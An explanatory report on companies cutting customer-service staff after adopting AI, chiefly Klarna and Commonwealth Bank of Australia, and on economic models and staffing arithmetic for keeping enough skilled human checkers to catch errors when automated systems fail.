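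Siemiatkowski gave a better standard in the CBS News interview, where he said Klarna's key measure was whether the assistant made fewer mistakes than people did. He said the company monitored this closely and also made sure the mistakes were less severe. This is the right comparison as long as the assistant and people get the same kinds of question. If the assistant gets mostly password resets and people get mostly disputed bills, the assistant could have a lower overall error rate and still do worse than people on every type of question they both handle.

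To check this, Klarna could have experienced agents compare the answers in a random sample of closed chats with the customer's account and the company's rules. It would also need a sample of human agents' chats, sorted by type of question. Testers posing as customers could also bring problems with known answers, which would work like seeded errors. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, did an informal version of this test in 2024. According to Ivanova, he found the assistant "underwhelming" because it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him to a person, but he praised it for not making things up. One person's test cannot establish an error rate, but it doesn't support the idea that the assistant routinely invented answers.

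### What changed in May 2025

Siemiatkowski made his remark about "lower quality" to Bloomberg in May 2025. He said Klarna would invest in human support and that customers should always be able to reach a person. CX Dive reports that Klarna began piloting what he called an "Uber type" of service, in which agents work remotely and choose their own hours. The company hoped to recruit students, professionals and entrepreneurs, and eventually replace the thousands of outsourced agents it still used.

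The change was smaller than the headlines implied. The pilot had two agents at the time of the interview, and the AI assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelancers, and described the company as "very much still AI-first". The promise of a human option was only partly new, since Siemiatkowski had told CBS News in 2024 that customers still had one.

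Klarna's spokesperson said the new role in the pilot would combine customer service with "real-time product feedback". If the company acts on that feedback, some of the error detection that agents do incidentally will have become an assigned task. But a handful of agents would see few of the complaints about any one fault, so the benefit depends on how much the pilot grows and which chats reach them.

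It is unclear what exactly had got worse. A later CX Dive article quotes Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who said customers had complained of generic answers and an assistant that could not handle complicated questions. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), a report by a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, says customer satisfaction "fell sharply" but gives no figure. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction after the launch.

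Siemiatkowski and Leggett could be right about quality even though Klarna's satisfaction figure showed nothing wrong, if customers with hard questions were unhappy and most others were not. Suppose 95% of customers have simple questions and their average rating rises from 80 to 82 out of 100, while the other 5% have hard ones and their average falls from 80 to 45. The overall average still rises slightly, to just over 80.

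The complaints that Leggett describes are also about failures that customers noticed. Someone who gets a vague answer about a disputed bill knows that the problem remains. Klarna's change of course therefore shows that the company heard about poor service and responded to it, but not whether any of the assistant's errors went undetected because there were fewer agents.

### Where Klarna stands in late 2026

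In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved Klarna $60 million, according to CX Dive. Klarna described satisfaction with it as "on-par" with human agents. The company's spending on customer service and operations still rose to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $42 million a year earlier, but it had 32% more active users and would presumably have spent even more without the assistant.

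Klarna's spending on customer service and operations has continued to rise, from $51 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $58 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Klarna, 2026). Spending rose about 5% per active customer but fell about 4% per dollar of purchases. The increase is consistent with Klarna paying for better human support, but it could also come from other operations in the same category. The release contains no figures for the assistant's performance.

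Klarna now includes human support in its premium service. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, an investor research note, cites Siemiatkowski's mid-2025 statement that Klarna would use humans for "VIP" service and AI for easy questions. If agents mainly serve customers who pay for membership, they will hear less about faults that affect everyone else.

Klarna is meanwhile giving AI more to do. On 17 November 2026 it opened a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. Klarna expects this assistant, which is separate from its customer service assistant, to handle other everyday requests too. When an assistant arranges a return itself, instead of explaining the returns policy and leaving the customer to act, its mistakes can cost the customer money.

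### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) has been more specific in admitting what went wrong when it tried to cut staff. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of an AI "voice bot" that answers phone calls. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that these were half of 90 planned cuts. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

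By contrast, the staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, reports in *WIN* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because, it said, the bank would not be open about call volumes.

The two claims could both be true, since the bot could have taken 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more. But the bank's figure seems too small to justify the cut. If a call takes an agent ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week take about 330 hours, or roughly nine full-time jobs. To free 45 jobs, calls would have to average about 50 minutes, unless the bank expected the bot to take many more calls later or expected other savings.

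In August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for several months. The bank apologized and let the 45 people keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payment.

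The employees whose jobs were at risk noticed the error because they were answering the extra calls. They also had a union that could take their evidence to a tribunal, and they were still at work when it did. Outsourced agents may have neither advantage when their supplier loses part of a contract.

The mistake was easy to notice, however, because customers wait longer and managers pay for overtime when a bank has too few people to answer the phones. A bot's wrong answer has neither effect if the caller hangs up satisfied. The dispute was about the number of calls rather than the accuracy of the bot's answers, so it does not show whether the bank's staff would have caught the bot's errors. The 45 jobs were also less than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre posts, too few to show what a large cut would do.

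The bank continued to automate after the reversal. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that it is extending an AI agent that connects customers to the appropriate support. Such an agent influences which problems reach a person. In November 2026 the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

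### How often companies reverse such cuts

Large AI-driven cuts were still uncommon in customer service in late 2025. Gartner (2025), a research company that sells advice to managers, surveyed 321 customer service leaders that October and found that 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Another 55% reported stable staffing while serving more customers. Gartner (2026) later reported, from a survey of the same size, that 31% had made or planned layoffs because of AI by early 2027, and that 63% were reducing staff gradually by not replacing people who left. If both releases describe the same 321 leaders, at least 18% must have reported both stable staffing and a gradual reduction. Some of them may have been describing planned reductions, or reductions so small that they still considered staffing stable.

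The figures may already be out of date. Employers attributed 87,714 job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to a count by the layoff-tracking firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited by Forkast. The count covers every kind of job, and employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Gartner's own analysts think the wider economy influenced most recent reductions.

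Two widely repeated claims about reversals are forecasts, not counts of companies that have already changed course. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organizations that expected to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. It published the prediction alongside a poll of 163 service leaders, 95% of whom planned to keep human agents, but a company can keep some agents and still dismiss most of them. Gartner (2026) then predicted that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles.

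Survey estimates of actual rehiring vary widely. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found that 32% of organizations that cut jobs in expectation of savings from AI had rehired staff, according to TechIntelPro. Forkast reports a similar range of 29% to 32% from the recruitment firm Robert Half. Careerminds found much higher rates in its survey of 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. About 33% of the companies that had made AI-led layoffs had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the jobs, and about 36% had rehired for more than half.

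All three companies sell services to employers who are cutting, planning or hiring staff, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Careerminds also overstates one result. It claims in a heading that 75% of organizations found the cuts cost more than they saved, but its own figures show 31%, with another 42% breaking even. The surveys cover different jobs and define rehiring differently, so averaging their results would be a mistake. In each survey, though, at least a substantial minority of companies had hired people back.

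Rehiring is a poor measure of missed errors. A company may rehire because demand grew, as CBA kept its staff when calls increased, or because customers disliked the chatbot. Two of the questions Careerminds asked are more relevant. Nearly 55% of respondents said the technology had needed more human oversight than they expected, and about 33% said they had lost critical skills with the people who left. Another 21% said AI had fully replaced the jobs without operational problems. Some of those companies no doubt made a sound decision, but a company whose remaining staff had failed to notice a chatbot's wrong answers would have given the same reply.

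## Why an organization may keep too few people to check

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both admitted errors of judgment that better managers might have avoided. But recent economic models suggest that an organization can run short of people to check the AI's work even if its managers foresee that skills will fade and that it will sometimes fail.

"Too few" can mean different things. A company whose customers suffer most of the harm from its errors may keep fewer checkers than would be best for the company and its customers together. Making it pay for that harm would help. Another company may keep the number that minimizes the total cost of checking and errors, yet still miss most errors on the day its AI breaks down. Making that company pay for the harm would not change how many checkers it keeps, because it already takes all of the harm into account.

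### Better software makes human skill worth less

In Gan and Gan's model, staff and an automated checker look for the same kind of error, and the organization combines their evidence. Sometimes the checker stops working and the staff have to work without it. The organization can keep them skilled by training them or by leaving them some routine work to do by hand, which costs more than automating it. If it does neither, they lose 15% of their skill each period.

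Evidence has diminishing returns in the model. A skilled person catches many errors that a weak checker misses but adds little to a checker that catches nearly everything, so the organization has less reason to pay for the skill when the checker is good. The person would be most useful when the checker is out of action, but that happens in only 20% of periods.

Gan and Gan work through an example with three checkers of different quality. For each checker, the organization bears all the harm from missed errors, wrongly flags 5% of correct cases, and chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost.

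| Quality of checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the organization with the weakest. But it leaves its staff no routine work to practise on. When the checker first fails after a long period without failures, they catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff at the organization with the weakest checker. People with no training for the task would catch 12.6%. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, but in this example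 the organization with the best system spends the least on it.

Even so, the best checker reduces the average share of errors missed from 15.0% to 8.8%. Suppose 1,000 errors arrive evenly over time, 800 while the checker works and 200 while it is out of action. The organization misses about 104 of the 800 and 46 of the 200 with the weakest checker, compared with about 5 and 83 with the best. A manager who wants to miss the fewest errors overall should choose the best checker, even knowing that the organization will miss more errors when it fails.

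That advice depends on errors being no more common during failures than at other times. Gan and Gan point out that a change to a system could disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time. If errors arrived more than about 2.7 times as often during failures, and neither organization changed its policy, the one with the best checker would miss more errors overall. The model also treats every missed error as equally harmful, but with the best checker, about 94% of the misses come in a fifth of the time, and an insurer that can correct a few wrong payments a week may not cope with hundreds.

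The recovery shown in the table is probably optimistic. The model assumes that training started in one period takes effect in the next, but an aircraft mechanic needs about 21 months at a certificated school. It also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, although a chatbot that invents a refund policy gives no sign that it has failed. Until someone noticed, the organization would have no reason to start retraining, and detection would stay near 21.5%, or lower if staff kept trusting the checker.

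Long trouble-free spells weaken the incentive further. Gan and Gan compare two checkers of middle quality that each fail 20% of the time. The first checker's failures are independent from one period to the next, and the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 in the model's units of cost, whether or not the checker is working today. The second typically works for about 33 periods and then fails for about eight, and the same unit of skill is worth 1.98 while it works and 4.38 once it has failed. The organization therefore has the least reason to train people when training could still prepare them for the failure. A manager who knows only that a checker works 80% of the time cannot tell whether its failures are independent or come in long runs.

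### Harm that the organization does not pay for

Organizations seldom pay for all the harm their errors cause. Suppose a checker costs a company $60,000 a year and prevents $150,000 worth of harm in that time. If the company would have had to pay for all of that harm, employing the checker saves it a net $90,000 a year. If it would have had to pay for only 30%, or $45,000, it saves $15,000 a year by cutting the job, even though its customers lose $105,000.

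In Gan and Gan's model, an organization that has the middle-quality checker and bears all the harm catches 50% of errors when the checker first fails. One that bears 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill and catches 23%. An organization that bears less than about 3.4% never pays for practice or training, even after the checker has failed.

A company may pay for only part of the harm it causes, even if the law makes it compensate every customer who proves a loss. Bauer (2026) explains why in *The Institutional Window*, a study of how contract law affects professionals who use AI. If customers can prove only half of the failures, a company that compensates them exactly for each proven failure pays for half of the harm. To cover all of it, the company would have to pay double each time, but American courts generally will not enforce a contract that sets damages far above the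 loss. Bauer assumes that people can prove 85% of failures in auditing, 70% in radiology, 50% in legal research and 25% in social work. These percentages are based on a judgment about how the occupations compare, and nobody has measured them.

Some proven failures also cost the organization little. A customer may not sue over a small loss if the case would cost more than it could recover. Bauer also says that premiums in the insurance pool for clinical negligence in Britain's National Health Service do not vary with the individual provider's risk. A hospital in such a pool saves little on premiums by catching more of its own errors.

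Cutting checkers may also reduce what a company pays for its errors. A clerk who spots a wrong decision usually leaves a record of it, which a customer could later use as evidence. If nobody spots the error, the customer may never learn of it, let alone prove it. The company is therefore least likely to pay for the errors that are hardest to notice, such as a chatbot's wrong answer that the customer believed.

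Liability for AI errors does not guarantee better checking. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares holding the developer of an AI system liable with holding the organization that operates it liable. In its model, operator liability can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. If paying claims is cheaper than employing checkers, the operator will pay the claims, so victims will be compensated but the errors will continue.

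Uncounted harm probably matters less for railroads and airlines than for social media. A derailment destroys the railroad's own property and closes its line, while a harmful video that TikTok fails to remove mostly hurts the people who watch it. Reputation and regulation can also make a company check more than its legal bills would justify.

### Skill that is seldom needed and can leave

Even a company that bears all the losses from its errors may not get the full benefit of the skills it maintains. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a company whose AI does a task better than its workers when it functions, but sometimes fails and leaves the task to them. Giving workers more of the work lowers output now but builds the skill they will need in the next period if the AI fails.

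The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). If workers cannot move to another employer, their skill earns the company money only when the AI fails. If the failure rate drops from 10% to 1%, the benefit of a more skilled worker is a tenth as large, so the company has much less reason to let the worker practise.

In the model by Singh and colleagues, greater AI capability does not make human skill less valuable, because the worker's skill adds nothing to the next period's output while the AI is working. In Gan and Gan's model, better checking software makes human skill less valuable because people and software examine the same cases. Their model better suits a radiologist who reads scans alongside AI. The model by Singh and colleagues better suits a specialist who takes over when an automated system stops, since noticing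 that something has gone wrong is not the hard part of that job.

The company in the model also pays for only enough practice to bring each worker to an adequate level of skill, because greater skill would mean higher wages for something it seldom uses. A worker who can keep a service running during a breakdown may not be expert enough to recognize a subtle error while the service appears to work.

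#### When workers can change employers

A company that pays to keep a worker skilled may lose that worker to a competitor. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that companies would not pay for training that is equally useful elsewhere, because other employers would bid up the trained worker's wage. Singh and colleagues apply this reasoning to two identical companies that pay the same wages but can offer workers different amounts of practice. If workers choose their employer mostly for reasons other than practice, such as location, each company provides no more practice than it would if its workers could not leave, and usually less.

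A company can profit from its competitor's training. In one example, a company that gives its workers full practice earns 7.465 per worker, while a company that gives none earns 7.732, about 3.6% more, because some of the workers its competitor trained later join it. This shows that free-riding is possible. But the AI in the example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the example is weak evidence of how often free-riding would happen with a reliable system.

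Mobility can also have the opposite effect, because a company can attract workers who care a lot about learning by giving them more of the work. Singh and colleagues find that companies competing this way favour workers whose skill is already close to the AI's, because letting them work reduces output less and the extra skill raises their future wages more. Beginners could therefore still get little practice, even though the organization will later need some of them as checkers.

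### How much work people must do to stay skilled

A more reliable AI reduces the company's reason to keep people practised, but in the same model it increases the amount of practice they need. Bauer takes the formula for this from Singh and colleagues and applies it to several occupations:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here h is the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves, instead of approving the AI's output, to keep their skill constant. The AI's failure rate is π. The learning rate, φ, is how quickly people gain skill from cases where the AI fails, and the erosion rate, γ, is how quickly they lose skill by leaving cases to the AI.

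People gain skill only when they are involved in a case and the AI fails, so their gain is proportional to φπh. They lose skill on the share of cases they leave to the AI, so their loss is proportional to γ(1 − h). Setting φπh equal to γ(1 − h) and solving for h gives the formula.

If people learn and forget at the same rate, the rates cancel and h becomes 1 / (1 + π). People would then have to work through about 91% of cases to keep their skill if the AI fails in 10% of cases, and about 99% if it fails in 1%. An organization that followed this rule would save almost no labour by using the AI, so few organizations would follow it.

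Bauer estimates the requirement at 92% of cases in radiology, where he assumes that AI fails in 10% of cases, and 75% in software development, where he assumes it fails in 30%. He also assumes the learning and erosion rates behind these figures. If the erosion rate were 50% lower or 50% higher, the requirement would range from 85% to 94% in radiology and from 60% to 82% in software development.

The most doubtful assumption is that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. A radiologist who reads a normal scan carefully learns something about how normal scans vary, even if the AI also called it normal. Bauer extends the formula to cover this possibility. The table shows the results for people who learn and forget at the same rate.

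| AI failure rate | Share of cases needed if only failures teach | Share needed if a correct case teaches half as much as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 61% |
| 10% | 91% | 65% |
| 1% | 99% | 66% |

The requirement still rises as the AI becomes more reliable, but only slightly. With Bauer's assumptions for radiology, it falls from 92% to 67%. He suspects that checking correct output teaches people little, and cites the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. But that experiment measured how accurately the radiologists read scans, not how much they learned from checking correct suggestions.

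The colonoscopy studies give mixed support, since doctors' unaided detection fell in Poland but not at the Japanese hospital with AI in half its rooms. If people work through only half of their cases and the AI fails in 10%, the formula requires them to learn ten times as fast as they forget. More likely, doctors learn something from ordinary cases too. They also still steer the camera and inspect the bowel when they use AI, which is far more practice than approving an answer on a screen.

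### Paying people to look for rare errors

Skilled people also have to make the effort to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that motivating this effort becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox", where the contract is the agreement that sets a worker's pay.

The problem arises because an employer can see whether the final answer was right, but not how carefully someone checked it. Suppose the employer pays a bonus, b, for each correct answer. The AI is wrong with probability p, careful checking catches a share q of its errors, and checking a case takes effort that the worker would want c in pay to make. A worker who approves everything is right with probability 1 − p. Careful checking raises that probability by pq, so it earns the worker an extra bpq on average. The worker will check only if bpq is at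 least c, so the bonus must be at least c / (pq).

If a checker's effort is worth $1 a case and checking catches 80% of errors, the bonus per correct answer must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. The minimum rises to $125 at an error rate of 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%. The work is the same at each error rate, but when the AI is usually right, the checker would receive most of the bonuses without checking.

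Paying a bonus for each error caught can make worthwhile checks too expensive. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the checker catches one error in every 125 cases, at a cost of $125 in effort. If a missed error costs the company $5,000, checking is well worth that effort. But to motivate the checker with bonuses, the company would have to pay about $15,600 for each error caught, so it would do better to skip the checks.

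Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes three ways a company might respond. It could delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Relying on the AI alone would look like an ordinary staffing cut. The company might even justify the cut by noting that its reviewers had caught very few errors, even though the way it paid them gave them little reason to look.

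#### Ways around the problem

Paying bonuses only on a random sample of cases does not help, because a company that checks one answer in ten has to make the bonus ten times as large to motivate the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment that rises in proportion to correct answers, the cost must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

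Yin and colleagues also consider more complicated rules, such as paying for overall accuracy or for agreement with other reviewers. The required payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but the minimum they establish grows much more slowly. For a worker who does not mind risk, it rises with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. If that rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum triples, while the minimum for simple bonuses becomes 100 times as large. The true cost under a complicated rule could be higher than this minimum, but the large figures in the bonus example apply only to simple bonuses.

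These results also assume that pay cannot fall below zero, which rules out fines. The prospect of losing a professional licence could keep a doctor attentive at a much lower cost, if someone can trace a missed error to the doctor. Bonuses can also replace part of a salary, so they become a problem only when they exceed what the company would have paid anyway.

Many people also check carefully without being paid for each error they find. Radiologists in Denmark still found cancers in scans that AI had rated as low-risk, which they could hardly have done if they had stopped looking whenever cancer was unlikely. However, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some evidence that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction is confident. The best policy it identified was to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones.

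That policy would let an organization manage with fewer checkers, each of whom would see more errors and so have more reason to pay attention. But nobody would check the cases in which the AI was confident and wrong. People would also get less practice on ordinary cases and lose the chance to notice unrelated problems in them.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors among the real cases and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. The incentive to check then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how often the AI is wrong. If the employer plants errors in 2% of cases, a $62.50 bonus for each one caught is enough to motivate the $1 of effort in the example. Workers catch 80% of the planted errors, so the bonuses cost an average of $1 a case, however reliable the AI becomes. The scheme fails if workers can recognize the planted errors, because they can then collect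 the bonuses without checking the other cases.

### How far the models apply

None of these models estimates how many more checkers a real organization needs. Gan and Gan describe their parameters as "illustrative, not estimated", so the fall from 75.0% to 21.5% shows how large the effect could be under one set of assumptions. The direction of the effect is better supported, because they prove it for a simpler, two-period version of the model under stated conditions. But an organization could fail to meet those conditions in several ways.

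Human and machine checks sometimes make each other more useful. For example, a program might mark a faint shadow that only an experienced radiologist could tell from healthy tissue, so a better program would give the hospital more reason to employ them. In Gan and Gan's model, this can happen only if the organization keeps its false-alarm rate below about 2.3% and people and software together catch fewer than half of the errors. If the software catches at least half with only basic human help, improving the software always reduces the incentive to maintain human skill. These results depend on how the model represents evidence, and real experts may use a program's output in ways the model does not include.

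The model also assumes that people combine their own evidence with the checker's correctly. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and colleagues. Radiologists with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. Those with the tool gave its predictions too little weight and did not account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information. An organization whose staff did the same would get less from a better checker than the 99.3% in the example suggests.

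Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes produce better results if it uses information the human does not have. An organization that chose software this way would keep its experts useful and might be less exposed when the software failed.

Training can also replace lost practice. Gan and Gan allow for this, and in their example the organization with the best checker still does a little training after stopping all routine practice. If training were cheaper or more effective than they assume, the organization might keep much more skill. But it would still have to choose to spend time on training, which would seem less worthwhile as the software improved.

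Skills also fade at different rates. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of performance on a manual approach than total experience. This supports the assumption that skills need regular use, but the researchers did not assign pilots to practise more or less, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the result. No study has yet traced the whole sequence from a better automated checker to less practice, weaker skills and more missed errors when the checker fails.

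Some organizations can also safely stop work until the checker is running again, though a hospital with an emergency patient cannot. An insurer could hold large claims for a few days, so it would need few people able to check them unaided.

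## How to set and fund the number of human checkers

An insurer that cannot put its claims on hold when its software fails needs to know how many checkers to employ. A rule such as "review 2% of claims" does not settle this, because it leaves open how long a new fault could continue before anyone caught it. The insurer can instead work back from the errors it wants to catch:

1. Name the kind of error to catch, such as valid claims that the system rejects.
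2. Set a target and a deadline, such as a 95% chance of catching a new fault within eight weeks.
3. Measure what reviewers catch by planting known errors among real cases.
4. Convert the number of reviews into hours, and the hours into posts.
5. Add a reserve for the people and skill the insurer will lose before replacements are ready.
6. Protect the money, so that nobody spends it on something else in a quiet year.

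Gan and Gan supply the methods for the tests and the reserve. The rest is ordinary staffing arithmetic.

### From reviews to posts

The insurer's system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, and reviewers recheck a random 2% of them, spending six minutes on each. That comes to 20,000 reviews, or 2,000 hours. If a full-time reviewer has 1,300 hours a year left after leave, training and meetings, the insurer needs about 1.5 full-time reviewers.

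A software update could make the system reject valid claims from people who have recently moved house, affecting one decision in 1,000. The team would need 2,995 random reviews for a 95% chance of including at least one of these decisions, since the chance that *n* reviews include none is 0.999ⁿ. At about 385 reviews a week, that would take about eight weeks, by which time the system would have made about 150 wrong rejections.

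This assumes that reviewers recognize every bad decision they see. If they recognize half, the fault lasts about twice as long, and halving the team doubles the time again.

| Share of decisions reviewed | Detection rate | Reviews for a 95% chance of one catch | Time needed | Bad decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2,995 | 8 weeks | 150 |
| 2% | 50% | 5,990 | 16 weeks | 300 |
| 1% | 50% | 5,990 | 31 weeks | 600 |

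To meet the eight-week deadline with reviewers who catch half of the errors, the insurer would have to review 4% of decisions, which takes about 3.1 posts.

Catching one error may not lead to an investigation, because the reviewer might correct the claim and treat the error as an isolated mistake. If the insurer investigates only after reviewers catch three similar errors, a team that reviews 2% of decisions and recognizes half of the errors in them needs about 33 weeks to prompt an investigation, compared with 16 if one error were enough. Investigating every error caught would therefore help about as much as doubling the team.

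Shortening reviews lets checkers do more of them, but can make each review less reliable. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical study of overloaded reviewers, cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that cut their time for each application. The patents they granted were also less likely to be valid.

The insurer could also concentrate reviews on high-risk claims, as the Swedish screening trial did with second readings. But a new fault may affect claims with low risk scores, so some reviews should stay random.

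### The wage saved and the harm added

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes that a reviewer of food-benefit payments costs $40 an hour, including benefits. At that rate, a reviewer paid for 2,080 hours a year costs $83,200, or $64 for each of 1,300 productive hours. Halving the insurer's team removes 1,000 hours of review and saves $64,000 a year.

The average number of bad decisions made before reviewers catch one is a better guide to harm than the 95% target. If reviewers see 2% of decisions and recognize half of the bad ones they see, they have a 1% chance of catching any given bad decision, so the system will make 100 bad decisions on average before the first catch. Halving the team lowers the chance to 0.5% and raises the average to 200, so each new fault produces about 100 more bad decisions.

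The cut saves the insurer $64,000. With one new fault a year, that saving outweighs the added harm only if a typical bad decision costs less than $640. If the typical bad decision is a wrongly rejected claim that costs a customer $2,000, customers lose $200,000. If it is a $50 overpayment, the added harm is $5,000 and the cut makes sense. With four new faults a year, the break-even point drops to $160 per bad decision.

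The average does not depend on how common the fault is, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but does harm more slowly. The calculation assumes that only reviewers can find the fault. Customers may complain about rejected claims within days, so the insurer should use it mainly for errors that customers are unlikely to notice or report. The insurer should also include losses that customers bear, which companies have reasons to leave out.

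### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The detection rate strongly affects these results, and the insurer cannot learn it from its ordinary records. To measure it, a tester can take already verified claims, change a detail in each, and slip them into the review queue. The tester must remove them before anyone is paid or refused.

Planting 100 errors a quarter would take reviewers only 40 hours a year. If the true detection rate is 50%, the measured rate will usually fall between 40% and 60% for a quarter, and between 45% and 55% for the year's 400 errors. Spreading the errors through the year is better than holding a test week, because people search less well when they no longer expect to find anything.

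The test must count false alarms too. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who guesses flags good and bad claims at the same rate, so their d′ is 0.

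A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good claims has a d′ of 1.645. The nuclear weapons inspectors in See's experiment caught 85% of defects but rejected 35% of good parts, which gives a d′ of about 1.42. They were slightly worse at telling good from bad, even though they caught a much larger share of the defects. A reviewer with a high d′ who catches few errors may only need to flag doubtful claims more readily, while one with a low d′ needs training or better information.

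To catch 90% of errors with 5% false alarms, the insurer's reviewers need a d′ of 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93. Gan and Gan measure capability by the square of d′, because the squares add when people and software contribute independent evidence. In their example with the middle-quality checker, staff score 2.71 alone and 8.96 with the software, so the software adds 6.25. Without the software, staff would need to score 8.56 to meet the 90% target.

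The same planted errors can reveal automation bias if the tester also scores the software alone. If the software scores 6.25 on its own but raises the reviewers' score by only 3, either it catches some of the same errors they do or they are using it badly, for instance by deferring to it. A drop in the software's own score on new cases would show that it had begun to fail unnoticed.

Small tests measure skill only roughly. In this example, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 with 100 bad and 100 good cases, and 0.16 with 400 good cases. The smaller test could distinguish a d′² of 2.71 from the required 8.56. It could not show whether skill had slipped since the last test, because one period without practice or training would lower d′² by only 0.37, and the standard error of d′² is about 0.8.

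Planted errors also cover only the kinds of error the tester thought of. To look for others, the insurer could have an experienced investigator reinvestigate a few randomly chosen claims from the beginning, including calling the garage.

### The reserve

Training cannot help until it is finished. Gan and Gan give an example in which an organization needs a capability of 1, loses 10% of its capability each period, and gets no benefit from new training for four periods. If it starts with exactly 1 when the software fails, it has 0.90 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729. To still have 1 in the last period before the training helps, it must start with

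1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

If a share *q* of capability survives each period and training first helps after *L* periods, the organization has to start with the required capability divided by *q* to the power of *L* − 1.

The same arithmetic works for headcount if people leave at a steady rate. An office that needs ten trained reviewers, loses 10% of them each quarter and takes a year to train a new one should start with about 14. If training took 21 months, the usual length of an aircraft mechanic's course, it should start with about 19. It may therefore be cheaper to shorten the training than to employ more people.

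The reserve can be smaller if new checkers are already being trained, if experienced people are available for hire, or if checking by hand during the failure maintains skills. People in reserve can also do other work, as the Swedish and Danish radiologists did. But they remain a useful reserve only if that work exercises the skill the organization will need, which is another reason to keep testing.

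### Paying for a guaranteed minimum

An organization that minimizes its average costs may choose to have very little ability to catch errors when its software fails, because such failures are rare. A regulator or board could override that choice by setting a guaranteed minimum, such as the ability to catch at least 50% of errors on any day the software fails.

Gan and Gan calculate the cost of that guarantee for an organization that bears all the harm from its errors. With the two weaker checkers, the guarantee adds no cost, because the organization already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%. That is still well below the 1.203 for the middle checker, so in this example the organization can buy the better software and pay for the guarantee at a lower total cost.

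With the guarantee, managers also don't have to estimate how often the software will fail, which they can seldom know for a new system. But the guarantee costs more for an organization that bears only 30% of the harm (0.190 extra with the best checker), so such an organization has more reason to resist the requirement or to satisfy it only on paper.

#### Keeping the money for checking

At $64 an hour, the insurer's 2,000 hours of review cost $128,000 a year, or about 13 cents per decision. If the insurer budgets 13 cents for every decision the system makes, the review budget will grow with the number of decisions. If the team instead stayed the same size while decisions increased by 30% a year, the share it reviewed would fall from 2% to about 0.9% after three years.

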